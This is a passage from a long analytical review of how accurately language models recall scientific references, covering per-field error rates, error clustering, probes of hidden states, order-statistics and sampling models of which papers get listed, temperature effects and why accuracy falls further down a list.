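Their lookup procedure could also have produced the result. When a reference included a DOI, the program fetched its record before trying the title. The original coral reference, with its wrong DOI, would lead the program to another paper's record, so the DOI would match and the title would not. The paper does not make clear whether such a DOI counted as correct, or how often the second check repaired these cases. The DOI results also seem inconsistent. In the comparison of citation styles, DOIs have the lowest error rate of the five parts, but the main table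 shows fewer correct DOIs than titles for most models.

Topaz and colleagues searched by title instead, so their figures on identifiers are easier to interpret. Of the 10,529 responses with a real title, 72% included an identifier that led to the right paper. If only PubMed numbers had counted, the share would have been about 42%. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

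### Do errors come together?

If errors in different parts of a reference were independent, all-fields accuracy would be the product of the field accuracies. For the verifiable references in the biomedical test, this product rule works almost perfectly:

0.971 × 0.958 × 0.517 = 48.1%, compared with a measured 48.3%.

But the good match is only weak evidence that the errors are independent, because journals and years were so often right that almost any pattern of errors would have given a similar result. The share of references with every field right can't be higher than the accuracy of the least accurate field, which is 51% if the 103 references without individual authors count as wrong. It also can't be lower than 44%, the figure if no reference had more than one wrong field.

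The rule fails badly over all listed references. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's five field rates for lists of ten multiply to 0.5%, but 8.4% of its references were fully correct, about 16 times as many. Fabricated references tend to have several wrong parts, and well-remembered ones tend to be right in every part. Topaz and colleagues had already excluded many of the references that were wrong throughout by requiring a real title and a matching identifier.

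Errors also cluster when models can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three such models the title and first author of each paper and asked for the full entry. The models got 83.6% of fields right. With about eight scored fields per entry, independent errors would have left roughly 24% of entries fully correct, but 50.9% were. The researchers found that the author, title and venue were often wrong together because the model had substituted a different entry. Testers therefore have to measure all-fields accuracy directly rather than estimate it from per-field accuracy.

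Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fed its references back into the model and recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. For each part of the reference, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the part is wrong. They tested the probes on topics not used in training and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong example a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

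Probes trained to find errors in one part of a reference scored 0.81–0.92 on that part but 0.46–0.59, close to guessing, on other parts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each part separately. Probes transferred noticeably better between parts in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, so the separation may be weaker in other models too.

This doesn't contradict the clustering of errors. A probe fitted to titles can't detect errors from the hidden states for author names, but a reference with a wrong title could still be more likely to have wrong authors. Names, titles and years are also such different kinds of text that a probe fitted to one might fail on another for reasons unrelated to errors.

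A further experiment gives reason to doubt that the separation is complete. Chen and colleagues identified small groups of neurons, the model's individual computing units, whose activity accompanied errors in a particular part of a reference. When they multiplied the title group's activity by four, title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 4.7%, but author accuracy also fell from 17.5% to zero and year accuracy from 48.5% to 10.6%. Switching off the author group raised author accuracy to 23.7%, a gain of only about six references, since each condition had around 100.

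### What a field score can show

A correct year or journal doesn't prove that a model remembers the paper, since it may have guessed from the title. Suppose a model knows the year for a share k of papers and guesses the rest, with a share g of its guesses being right. Its expected score, s, is then

s = k + (1 − k) × g, which gives k = (s − g)/(1 − g).

Naim and colleagues used this correction, with g at one half, for their recognition test. If one guess in five were right, for example, the 95.8% score for years in verifiable references would drop only to 94.8%, but the 65.0% score in partial matches would drop to 56%, and a score of 30% would drop to 12.5%. Nobody knows the true value of g for these tests. A tester could estimate it by asking people who don't know the papers to guess the years from the titles.

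Guessing therefore matters most for middling and low scores. It also makes the ranking of fields a poor guide to what a model has memorized, because a model can rarely guess a coauthor's name but can more easily guess a year or venue. Smith and colleagues' quality score limits how much a lucky guess can add by giving the year and venue a weight of 0.15 each, compared with 0.20 for the authors and 0.25 each for the title and identifier.

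Longer author lists are harder to get right because each extra name is another chance for error. For example, if a model had a 95% chance of getting each name right, independently of the others, it would get 86% of three-name lists right, 74% of six-name lists and 54% of twelve-name lists.

In the errors that Topaz and colleagues describe, the first author was usually right and the others invented. A pass-or-fail score for the whole author list doesn't show this pattern, but testers can show it by also reporting how often the first author is right and what share of all the listed names is correct.

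## Why does a list of ten show a model's surest answers and not its average?

Field scores describe only the papers a model lists, which probably aren't picked at random. Someone asked to name ten rivers will name rivers they know well, so their score is a poor guide to what they know about other rivers. If models do the same, a list of ten measures what a model knows best. Basic probability theory shows how far this can be above the model's average, and what changes if the model is a poor judge of what it knows.

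### The mean of the largest probabilities

Suppose a topic has N papers, and a model would cite paper i correctly with probability pᵢ if asked about it. The model's average knowledge is the mean of all N probabilities. If a tester asks for k papers, and the model lists the ones it is surest of and is always surer of papers with higher pᵢ, then the expected accuracy of the list is the mean of the k largest probabilities.

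If a model's probabilities of citing five papers correctly are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, but a list of the two it is most likely to get right has an expected accuracy of 0.8. Smith and colleagues call their scores from lists of ten order statistics, the statistical term for values at a given rank in a sorted set, such as the second largest. They add that if a model can rank what it knows by strength, its lists will over-represent easy and canonical references.

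Under these assumptions, if a model lists k of N papers with an expected accuracy of L, its average knowledge is between kL/N and L. For a list of ten out of 100 papers with an expected accuracy of 90%, the average is between 9% and 90%.

To get a single number, we have to assume how the probabilities are distributed. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the average is 0.5. Picture the N probabilities as random points on a line from 0 to 1. They cut the line into N + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of 1/(N + 1). The largest probability therefore lies one gap below 1 on average, the next largest lies two gaps below, and so on down to k gaps. The mean of the numbers from 1 to k is (k + 1)/2, so

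expected list accuracy = 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)).

With N = 100 and k = 10, this is 1 − 11/202, or about 0.95. The model would get about 19 out of 20 listed references right, even though it could correctly cite only half of the papers on the topic. If the list covers the whole topic, k equals N and the formula gives 0.5, because the model no longer leaves anything out.

### Larger topics look better known

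The same formula shows what happens to a list of ten when only the size of the topic changes. Average knowledge is 50% in every row of this illustration:

| Papers on the topic | Expected accuracy of a list of ten |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 32 | 83% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,200,000 | over 99.999% |

The sizes 32 and 1,200,000 come from Smith and colleagues' topics on rural school dropout and climate change, respectively. One of their best models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.43 on rural school dropout and 0.90 on climate change. Selection alone could account for some of that gap, since a larger topic gives the model more chances to find ten papers it knows well. In the illustration, selection produces a gap of 17 points between the two topics.

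Smith and colleagues found that 37 of their 38 models scored higher on larger topics, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. They use the number of works on a topic to estimate how often the topic appears in training text, but acknowledge that this number also reflects how many distinct facts the topic contains and that their framework doesn't separate the two. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that models know a larger share of the literature on large topics. A model could know a smaller share of the climate literature than of the school-dropout literature and still produce a better list of ten on climate.

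### The ceiling

A list of ten can also hide large differences between models. Suppose a topic has 1,000 papers, each with a random number u between 0 and 1. Of two invented models, Model A cites each paper correctly with probability u⁴ and Model B with probability u, so their averages are 0.20 and 0.50. Model A's probability is about 0.06 or lower for half of the papers, but close to 1 for a few.

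| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge | 20% | 50% |
| Expected accuracy of a list of ten | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all ten are correct | about 80% | about 95% |

Model B knows 2.5 times as much, but the two scores are less than two points apart. This is because the ten largest values of u are all very close to 1, and raising such numbers to the fourth power hardly changes them.

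Model A still makes about four times as many mistakes as model B, but mistakes are so rare that a tester would need about 400 references from each model, or 40 topics of this kind, before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. Even a very large test might rank models wrongly. A model that knew 100 of the 1,000 papers perfectly and nothing about the rest would have an average of 10% and a list accuracy of 100%, higher than model B's.

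Measured scores show some signs of a ceiling. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.847 on Smith and colleagues' scale, and its scores had almost no correlation with topic size (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, arguing that nearly all of the model's references were correct however large the topic. But it scored 0.43 on rural school dropout, so that can't be true of every topic.

The other leading models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.76–0.81, well below the 99% of the illustration. Part of the shortfall comes from the scale, which multiplies a reference's accuracy by its relevance to the topic and gives no credit for details that the checking program can't confirm. When four people checked a sample of the program's verdicts, all 17 disagreements concerned real papers that it had failed to confirm, so even a perfect list might score less than 1. The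 models may also be worse at picking their best-known papers than the simple model assumes.

### When sureness is a poor guide

So far we have assumed that the model lists the papers it knows best. To relax this, we can give each paper an unbounded latent score for how well the model knows it and a separate number for how sure the model is, which determines whether the model lists the paper. The two numbers may be closely correlated or hardly correlated at all.

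Plant and animal breeders have a similar problem, because they select by what they can measure but want better genes. The formula for this in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* carries over to lists of papers:

mean latent score of the listed papers = μ + ρ × σ × I

- μ is the mean latent score of all papers on the topic.
- σ is the standard deviation of the latent scores, which measures how widely they vary.
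- ρ is the correlation between sureness and latent score. It is 1 if sureness is a perfect guide and 0 if it is no guide at all.
- I is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the mean sureness of the listed papers exceeds that of all papers.

If sureness follows a normal curve, the selection intensity I is z/q, where q is the share of papers that the model lists and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* derives this by averaging over the part of the curve above the cut-off. I is about 1.75 for the top 10% and about 2.67 for the top 1%. *Simulation of sugar kelp (Saccharina latissima) breeding* uses 1.75 for the best tenth of the plants and zero for a random tenth. The intensities measured in the simulated kelp were close to the theoretical values.

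For example, if the latent scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and ρ is 0.5, a list of the top 10% has a mean latent score of 50 + 0.5 × 20 × 1.75 = 67.5. For a list of the top 1%, the mean is 76.7. If ρ is zero, both lists have a mean of 50, and the listed papers are an average sample of the topic.

A latent score isn't a percentage of correct references. To convert it, suppose that the model cites a paper correctly whenever the latent score is above some threshold, and set the threshold so that either 20% or 50% of the papers pass. For a list of ten from 1,000 papers, the normal curve then gives these expected accuracies:

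| Correlation ρ | Average knowledge 20% | Average knowledge 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The ceiling becomes a serious problem only when sureness is a good guide to whether an answer is right. At a correlation of 0.25, the list overstates what both models know, but the gap between their list scores is still about as large as the gap between their averages. At 0.8, the gap between their list scores shrinks to two points.

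The table also shows that list accuracy depends on both how many papers a model knows and how well it picks the ones it knows. A model that knows 20% of the papers and picks well (ρ = 0.8) scores 98%, while a model that knows 50% and picks less well (ρ = 0.5) scores 94%. The first model is better for a user who wants ten usable references, but a tester who took the scores as a measure of knowledge would rank the two models in the wrong order.

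### How good is the guide?

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for references, but studies of other tasks give a rough idea. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested how well different measures separate right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a model assigns to its whole answer had an average AUC of 0.71 on short factual questions based on Wikipedia and 0.56 on long answers, where 0.5 is chance. The average uncertainty about each piece of text scored between 0.44 and 0.63, depending on the task.

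If half of the answers are right and the normal curves of the last table apply, an AUC of 0.56 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.13, and 0.71 to about 0.46. A model with an average knowledge of 50% would then get between 64% and 91% of a ten-paper list right. These figures are rough because the probability of an answer to a given question isn't the same as the tendency to list a given paper. But they suggest that even a mediocre guide to what the model knows can make a list much more accurate than the model's average.

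For references, the best evidence comes from asking the same question several times. Naser ran each prompt three times. The check confirmed 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one run, but 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. Xu and colleagues also found that models repeat valid citations more than invented ones, and suggest that a model recalls strongly encoded papers consistently but invents citations more arbitrarily. The references a model is more likely to write are therefore more likely to be real.

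This evidence mostly concerns titles, and as Chen and colleagues' results show, a real title often comes with the wrong authors.

A model can also have information about what it knows that doesn't affect what it lists. Agrawal and colleagues scored titles that GPT-4 had produced by how consistently it answered further questions about them. The real book *JavaScript: The Good Parts* scored 1, while the invented title "Understanding Network Management: Concepts, Standards, and Models", whose closest match was a different book, scored 0. GPT-4 had still produced the invented title, even though its later answers about it were inconsistent. The sureness that matters for a list is therefore whatever determines what the model writes.

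### A model does not sort papers

The main objection to the order-statistics model is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than ranking the papers on a topic and copying out the top ten. The text it is most likely to write is not necessarily the text it is most likely to get right. For instance, it may list a famous paper more readily than an obscure one whose details it would give just as accurately.

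The order of details in a reference can also affect which paper the model lists. In APA style the authors come first, so the model has to choose a surname before it writes the title. Suppose it gives the surname Smith a probability of 40%, split equally among eight papers, and Lindqvist a probability of 30%, all from one paper. If the model always takes the most likely next token, it writes "Smith" and then lists a paper that had a probability of 5%, even though Lindqvist's paper, at 30%, was the most likely reference as a whole.

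Smith and colleagues found something similar in small models. The name "Smith" appeared in Qwen3 8B's lists for all 24 topics, and its 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames. They think many of these are common surnames used to fill the author field rather than researchers the model recalled. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. The model strongly tended to name this real book but was unreliable about its publication year.

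### Drawing papers without replacement

Successive sampling without replacement is closer to what a model does. Each paper gets a weight for how readily the model writes it. A paper's chance of coming first on the list is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The model then removes that paper, because the prompt forbids repeats, and draws the next one from the remaining papers in the same way.

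Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) show in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that drawing papers one at a time is equivalent to sorting them with noise. The sorting procedure adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each paper's weight, then lists the k papers with the largest totals. Each possible list has exactly the same probability under both methods. With very little noise, the procedure sorts the papers by weight, which gives the order-statistics model if the weights also track pᵢ. A list can therefore miss the best-known papers because the noise pushes them down the ranking or because the weights were wrong to begin with.

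Statisticians also call successive sampling the Plackett–Luce model. According to *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026), it is context independent, meaning that the relative odds of two papers do not depend on which other papers are available. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because each reference it writes becomes part of the text it continues. After the model lists two papers on bleaching in the Red Sea, a third on that topic may become more likely than it was at the start.

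### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The model computes a score φ for each possible next token, and at temperature T the probability of a token is proportional to exp(φ/T). At T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the token with the highest score, and as T rises, the probabilities become more equal.

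The effect on a list is easier to see if the temperature acts on whole papers, so that each weight w becomes w^(1/T). Suppose that a topic has 100 papers. Ten of them have a weight of 10 and a 95% chance of being correct, and the other 90 have a weight of 1 and a 45% chance. Average knowledge is 50%. Drawing ten papers without replacement then gives, on average:

| Temperature | High-weight papers among the ten | List accuracy |
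|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 87% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 57% |
| Very high | 1 | 50% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. At a temperature of 1, each high-weight paper appears in about 46% of lists and each of the others in about 6%. The first figure is less than ten times the second because a paper can appear only once in a list, however large its weight.

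A tester cannot measure average knowledge by turning up the temperature. In a real model, temperature acts on every token, including those in author names and years, so a high setting would also garble the details of papers that the model knows. A low temperature does not guarantee a good list either, because it removes the noise but leaves the weights unchanged. If the model gave its largest weights to papers that it knew badly, lowering the temperature would make the list worse.

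Smith and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0, except for those that reason before answering. Of the references Llama 3.1 8B produced, 42% were entirely unverified, compared with 13% for the 405B version. Random sampling can't explain these failures. Either the small model had learned few papers well enough to cite them, or it gave too much weight to the wrong text, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

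Topaz and colleagues could not set the temperature for every model. Where they couldn't, they used the provider's default, so they describe their results as applying to models as deployed. Differences between models in such a test may partly reflect different default temperatures.

### Where invented papers fit in

The order-statistics model covers only real papers, but successive sampling can also include invented ones. If we add 10,000 possible inventions, each with a weight of 0.01, to the 100 papers in the last example, the inventions have a combined weight of 100, compared with 190 for the real papers. At a temperature of 1, a list of ten would then contain about 3.7 invented references on average. But any particular invention would appear in only about 0.04% of lists, while each high-weight paper would appear in about 31%.

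This would explain why the references that recurred in Naser's runs were so often real. A model has many ways to invent a paper, so it rarely invents the same one twice, even if it invents several in every list.

### Has anyone fitted such a model?

No published study appears to have fitted successive sampling to references a model recalled from memory. Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size and the number of works on the topic. They chose the curve because it is easy to work with and stays between 0 and 1. They were also motivated by a theory that networks store concepts in overlapping form, so that rare ones get lost in the noise, but they say they did not derive the curve from it.

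*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answers as random draws in which some items are more likely than others, but it studies mathematical theorems and human diseases. When asked 30,000 times for 20 theorems, the models kept repeating a few famous ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. The models produced more distinct theorems at a temperature of 1 than at 0.7, and more still when they could choose from all tokens instead of only the most likely ones.

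The nearest fitted statistical model for papers comes from Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. They took 120 real papers on a machine-learning technique, showed eleven language models random sets of 30 titles and abstracts, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. In their formula, the probability of a set of citations is proportional to the product of the weights of the papers in it. This formula resembles successive sampling but ignores the order in which papers are chosen.

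The weights were far from equal. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of each model's citations, while random choice would have given it 15.6%. Every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 of the sets. With the estimated weights, the formula predicted how many of the eleven models would cite each paper much better than an assumption of independent choices did. When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten in a pilot, the models cited 22–27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference, so their preferences showed only when the list had to be short.

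The researchers had replaced the papers' authors and years with made-up ones, which still accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly through the surnames. The models were shown the titles and abstracts, so the experiment tested which papers they prefer, not which they can recall. To fit successive sampling to recalled references, a tester would have to estimate the weights from many lists on the same topic, then ask the model about the same papers one by one to estimate pᵢ. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show how well a model's choice of papers tracks what it knows.

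## Does accuracy fall as the list gets longer?

If a model starts with the papers it recalls best, the references further down its list should be wrong more often. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking nine open-weight models for 5, 10 and 15 references on the same computer science topics. Title accuracy fell with each increase in all nine models, from a mean of 44.7% for five references to 35.6% for ten and 30.1% for fifteen.

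Accuracy fell proportionally more for some parts of a reference than for others. Between lists of five and lists of fifteen, average author accuracy dropped from 14.8% to 9.0%, a relative drop of 39%, while year accuracy dropped from 41.5% to 31.2%, a relative drop of 25%. Year accuracy may fall less because a model can sometimes guess the year of a paper it has learned little about.

### What the averages hide

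A list's accuracy is an average over all its references, so it overstates the accuracy of the later ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 55.2% of titles right in lists of five, or 2.76 titles per list, and 43.1% in lists of ten, or 4.31 titles. If the longer list starts with the same five references, the next five add only 1.55 correct titles, an accuracy of 31%. In lists of fifteen, 34.4% of titles were right, or 5.16 per list, so on the same assumption the last five add 0.85 correct titles, an accuracy of 17%.

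The last two columns of this table give the results of the same calculation for other models (all figures are percentages of titles):

| Model | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 15 | Implied, items 6–10 | Implied, items 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 55.2 | 43.1 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.8 | 43.4 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
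| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.1 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Average of nine models | 44.7 | 35.6 | 30.1 | 26.5 | 19.1 |

The length of the list can change which model looks better. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct leads Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by nine points when each is asked for five references. The two are level at ten references, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct leads by six points at fifteen.

The small decline for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may mean that it knows more papers moderately well, or just that it is worse at putting its best-known papers first. A model that listed papers in random order would be equally accurate at every position, however much it knew, so a small decline doesn't necessarily show broad knowledge.

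The implied figures depend on the assumption that a longer list extends the shorter one. According to one caption in the paper, the results cover the first N references of each prompt, which would fit this assumption. But the total of about 12,000 references per model matches separate lists of 5, 10 and 15 references (50 topics × 8 citation styles × 30 references), and a model asked for 15 papers may choose different ones from the start. The figures are also less certain than thousands of references would suggest, because they come from only 50 topics.

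### A jump at the third reference

Chen and colleagues also plotted the error rate at each position, pooling all models and list lengths. Errors were least common in the first two references, rose sharply at the third, and then levelled off. They conclude that models use up their most reliable memories early.

The plateau doesn't quite fit the table. If accuracy were the same from the third reference onwards, items 6–10 and 11–15 would be equally accurate. That holds for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the nine-model average drops by another seven points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's accuracy almost halves. Asking for more references may make the whole list worse, including the beginning, which would reconcile the two results. A separate plot for each list length would show whether this happens.

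Pooling can also create a plateau that no single list has. Suppose a model knows three papers on half of the topics and twelve on the other half, and lists these before inventing the rest. On average, items 1–3 are 100% correct, items 4–12 are 50% correct and items 13–15 are all wrong. The average curve stays at 50% for nine items, although every list switches directly from all correct to all wrong. Real topics differ enough for this to matter, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's title accuracy ranged from near zero on some topics to over 90% on others.

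### Longer lists from other models

Other tests showed little or no decline. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent relationship between list length and the share of invalid references. They conclude that models invent references because they lack bibliographic knowledge, whatever the length of the list.

The two results are easier to reconcile if most of the loss comes right after the second reference. Suppose 70% of the first two titles and 27% of later ones are correct, which roughly matches the nine-model averages for lists of five and ten. Expected accuracy is then 44% for a list of five, 36% for ten, 31% for twenty and 30% for thirty. Most of the decline occurs before lists reach ten references, so a test that starts at ten would largely miss it.

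The topics also differed in breadth. Xu and colleagues used whole branches of computer science, such as databases or robotics, while Chen and colleagues used narrower subjects, such as "storage systems and key-value stores". A model should take longer to run out of familiar papers on a broad topic.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 published papers, requesting as many as each paper cited. The correlation between the number requested and the existence rate was −0.10. This accounts for only 1% of the variation, though they call the correlation moderate. If existence rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, a list one standard deviation longer would have an existence rate two points lower on average.

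The length of each list followed the paper's own bibliography and was not assigned at random. Papers with long bibliographies may differ in field and age from those with short ones, and GPT-4o's existence rates were higher in the humanities and social sciences than in the exact sciences. The correlation supports the conclusion of Algaba and colleagues that long lists are not the main reason for low existence rates, but it can't show how much accuracy would fall if someone asked for more references for the same paper.

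### Are repeated references more likely to be real?

If accuracy falls because a model gives its surest answers first, its surer answers must be more likely to be correct. One way to measure sureness is to see which references a model gives again when asked the same question. In Naser's three runs, 88.9% of recurring references were real, against 28.6% of the others, which suggests that surer answers are more often correct. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in repeated runs of GPT-5. On average, 51% of its valid titles repeated one it had already given, compared with 4% of its invalid titles.

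Agreement between models is an even better sign. Naser counted how many of the ten models had produced each title:

| Models that gave the title | Share of titles confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three | 91.8% |
| Four | 92.1% |
| Five or more | 97% |

Among all titles that at least three models gave, the share was 95.6%. Naser recommends both repetition and agreement as easy ways to screen references without searching a database.

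These gaps probably overstate how well confidence tracks accuracy. If two models name the same real paper but word its title differently, the titles are counted separately, and both may miss the strict score needed for confirmation. The same wording errors can therefore lower both the count of models naming a paper and its chance of being confirmed. The figures may also include answers to the prompts that supplied candidate papers, where models would be likely to pick many of the same ones.

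Models can also agree because they learned from the same text. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either gave, while most pairs of models shared 15–25%. If an error is common in the literature, several models may learn it. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference, with a wrong title beginning "Augmix", in 16 published papers.

### Asking a model about its own references

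Earlier researchers asked models whether their references were real. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues had models including GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each produce 1,000 titles, five for each of 200 computer science topics. For a direct check, they asked the model ten times whether a title existed and recorded how often it answered yes. For an indirect check, they asked three times, in separate conversations, who wrote the work, and measured how well the answers agreed.

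For GPT-4, the best direct check had an AUC of 0.89 and the indirect check 0.88, and combining the two kinds of check did better than either alone. The checks worked poorly for GPT-3 and the smaller Llama 2 models. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model can, in this sense, "know" when it is hallucinating.

But consistent answers don't prove that a reference is real. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect check also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a real paper when the model recalls its title but not its authors. This could happen often, since models get author lists wrong more often than any other part of a reference.

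Later results for direct questions are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues showed 13 newer models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was real. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the lowest rate of invalid references in its own lists (14%), was right 35% of the time. The references may have been unusually hard to judge, because the invalid ones had passed peer review. Even so, asking a model whether a reference is real seems to be a different and less reliable way to measure its confidence than seeing how often it writes the reference.

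When a model flags a reference as invented in a self-check, it may also be reacting to the reference's style. Naser trained a small classifier on 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors and the publication year, without consulting a database or asking a language model. It had an AUC of 0.88, or 0.83 on references from models it had not seen in training. Invented references had fewer authors on average, and only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Agrawal and colleagues used different data, but a model checking references could rely on similar clues.

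### Other reasons for the decline

Even if models give their surest answers first, that alone may not explain why accuracy falls so steeply. In the previous section's illustration with evenly spread probabilities, a model choosing from 1,000 papers would lose only half a point between a list of five and a list of fifteen, but the nine models lost almost 15 points on average. Either they can recall very few papers reliably, or something else makes later references worse.

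A model continues its own text, so a wrong reference could make further wrong references more likely. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of effect in conversations. They started with 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, had another model ask follow-up questions, and required the tested models to cite sources. Hallucinations became more common in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to early errors carrying forward. This is only indirect evidence, because the follow-up questions may also have been harder and a list of references is not a conversation.

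Long answers may be harder to write correctly in a rigid format. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both required JSON, a machine-readable format. In Xu and colleagues' test, 49% of the answers from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small ByteDance model, were valid JSON, but those contained only 39% of the references requested. The model's longer lists therefore seem to have failed more often or stopped early. Because Xu and colleagues left unreadable answers out of their error rates, they could have missed some of the decline in accuracy in such models.

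A fixed format can also prevent a model from indicating that it has run out of papers. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 had to answer in JSON without explanations. This effectively ruled out "I don't know" and, according to the paper, encourages the model to invent plausible references. Xu and colleagues' prompt went further and required exactly the requested number of references. Algaba and colleagues imposed no format and found only a weak decline, but their test differed in too many other ways to show that the format was responsible.

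A model may run out of real papers to list because few exist on the topic. Rural school dropout, for example, has 32 works, so a perfect list of fifteen would have to include almost half of them. This can't explain the results of Chen and colleagues, whose topics included compilers and medical imaging, both with far more than fifteen papers.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A tester could collect a list of ten papers, then ask for an eleventh in a fresh conversation. Naming the first ten in the prompt would put any invented titles among them back into the model's context, so it would be better to leave them out. Instead, a program could ask for a single paper on the same topic, in a new conversation each time, until the model gives one that isn't among the ten. (This needs a temperature above zero, or the model may give the same answer every time.) The tester could then compare the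 new papers with the eleventh references in ordinary long lists.

A second test would lengthen the output without adding errors. The model would copy out ten correct references on an unrelated subject, in the required format, before listing papers on the topic. If longer output itself lowers accuracy, even the first papers listed on the topic should be less accurate than usual.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

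| Explanation | Eleventh paper in a fresh conversation | First papers after copying ten references |
|---|---|---|
| The model has used up its best-known papers | Still poor | As good as usual |
| Earlier errors cause later ones | Better | As good as usual |
| Long, formatted output strains the model | Better | Worse |
| The topic has few papers | Still poor, but only on small topics | As good as usual |

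Accuracy may fall for several reasons at once, so how much each one lowers it matters more than whether it has any effect. For example, accuracy might drop from 60% for first references to 20% for eleventh references in ordinary lists. If 25% of eleventh references are correct in fresh conversations, the earlier text explains only 5 of the 40 points lost.

The tester should also repeat the long-list request with "up to fifteen" in place of "fifteen". A model that can detect when it has no more real papers to list would then stop early. If it still filled the list with invented papers, the fixed number would not be the main problem.

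### Reporting accuracy as a curve

Instead of one score for a list of ten, a tester can report accuracy at every length. Let cᵢ be 1 if the reference at position i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of the first k references is

A(k) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)/k.

If the first six references are right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, A(k) is 100% at k = 1 and 2, then 67%, 75%, 60% and 50%. Averaging these values over many topics gives the curve for a model. A second curve shows the share of lists with a correct reference at each position. Sudden drops are easier to see on this curve because A(k) also counts all the earlier references.

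The curve allows a fairer comparison between models that write lists of different lengths. GPT-5-mini's lists were shorter and more accurate than DeepSeek V3.1's. Naser suggests that developers may have trained GPT-5-mini to cite only when confident. Comparing the first five references from each model would show whether GPT-5-mini is more accurate only because it stops earlier. Since some lists end early, the tester should also state how many reach each length. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole topics, because references in the same list are not independent.

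Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, use a similar graph called a risk–coverage curve. They sort a fixed set of questions by the system's confidence and plot the error rate among answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). Coverage can also mean the share of a target set that a model cites correctly, so "answered share" is a clearer name here.

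If a model listed all N papers on a topic from surest to least sure, the first k would give one point on a curve of risk against the share answered, with a share of k/N and an expected risk of 1 − A(k). At k = N, the accuracy would equal the model's average knowledge. A list of fifteen papers on a topic with 1,000 covers only the first 1.5% of this curve, so extending it to the other end would be guesswork.

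A real list can only approximate even that first part, since a model may skip papers it knows well or put them in the wrong order. Agrawal and colleagues sorted titles by self-check score instead of list order. They then plotted a risk–coverage curve for the titles the model had produced, showing the share of invented titles among those kept against the share of all titles kept. A tester could draw one such curve with references sorted by list position and another with the same references sorted by how often they recur in repeated runs. If the second curve had a much lower error rate at the same share kept, position would be a poor guide to the model's confidence.

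## How does a paper's fame affect whether a model lists it?

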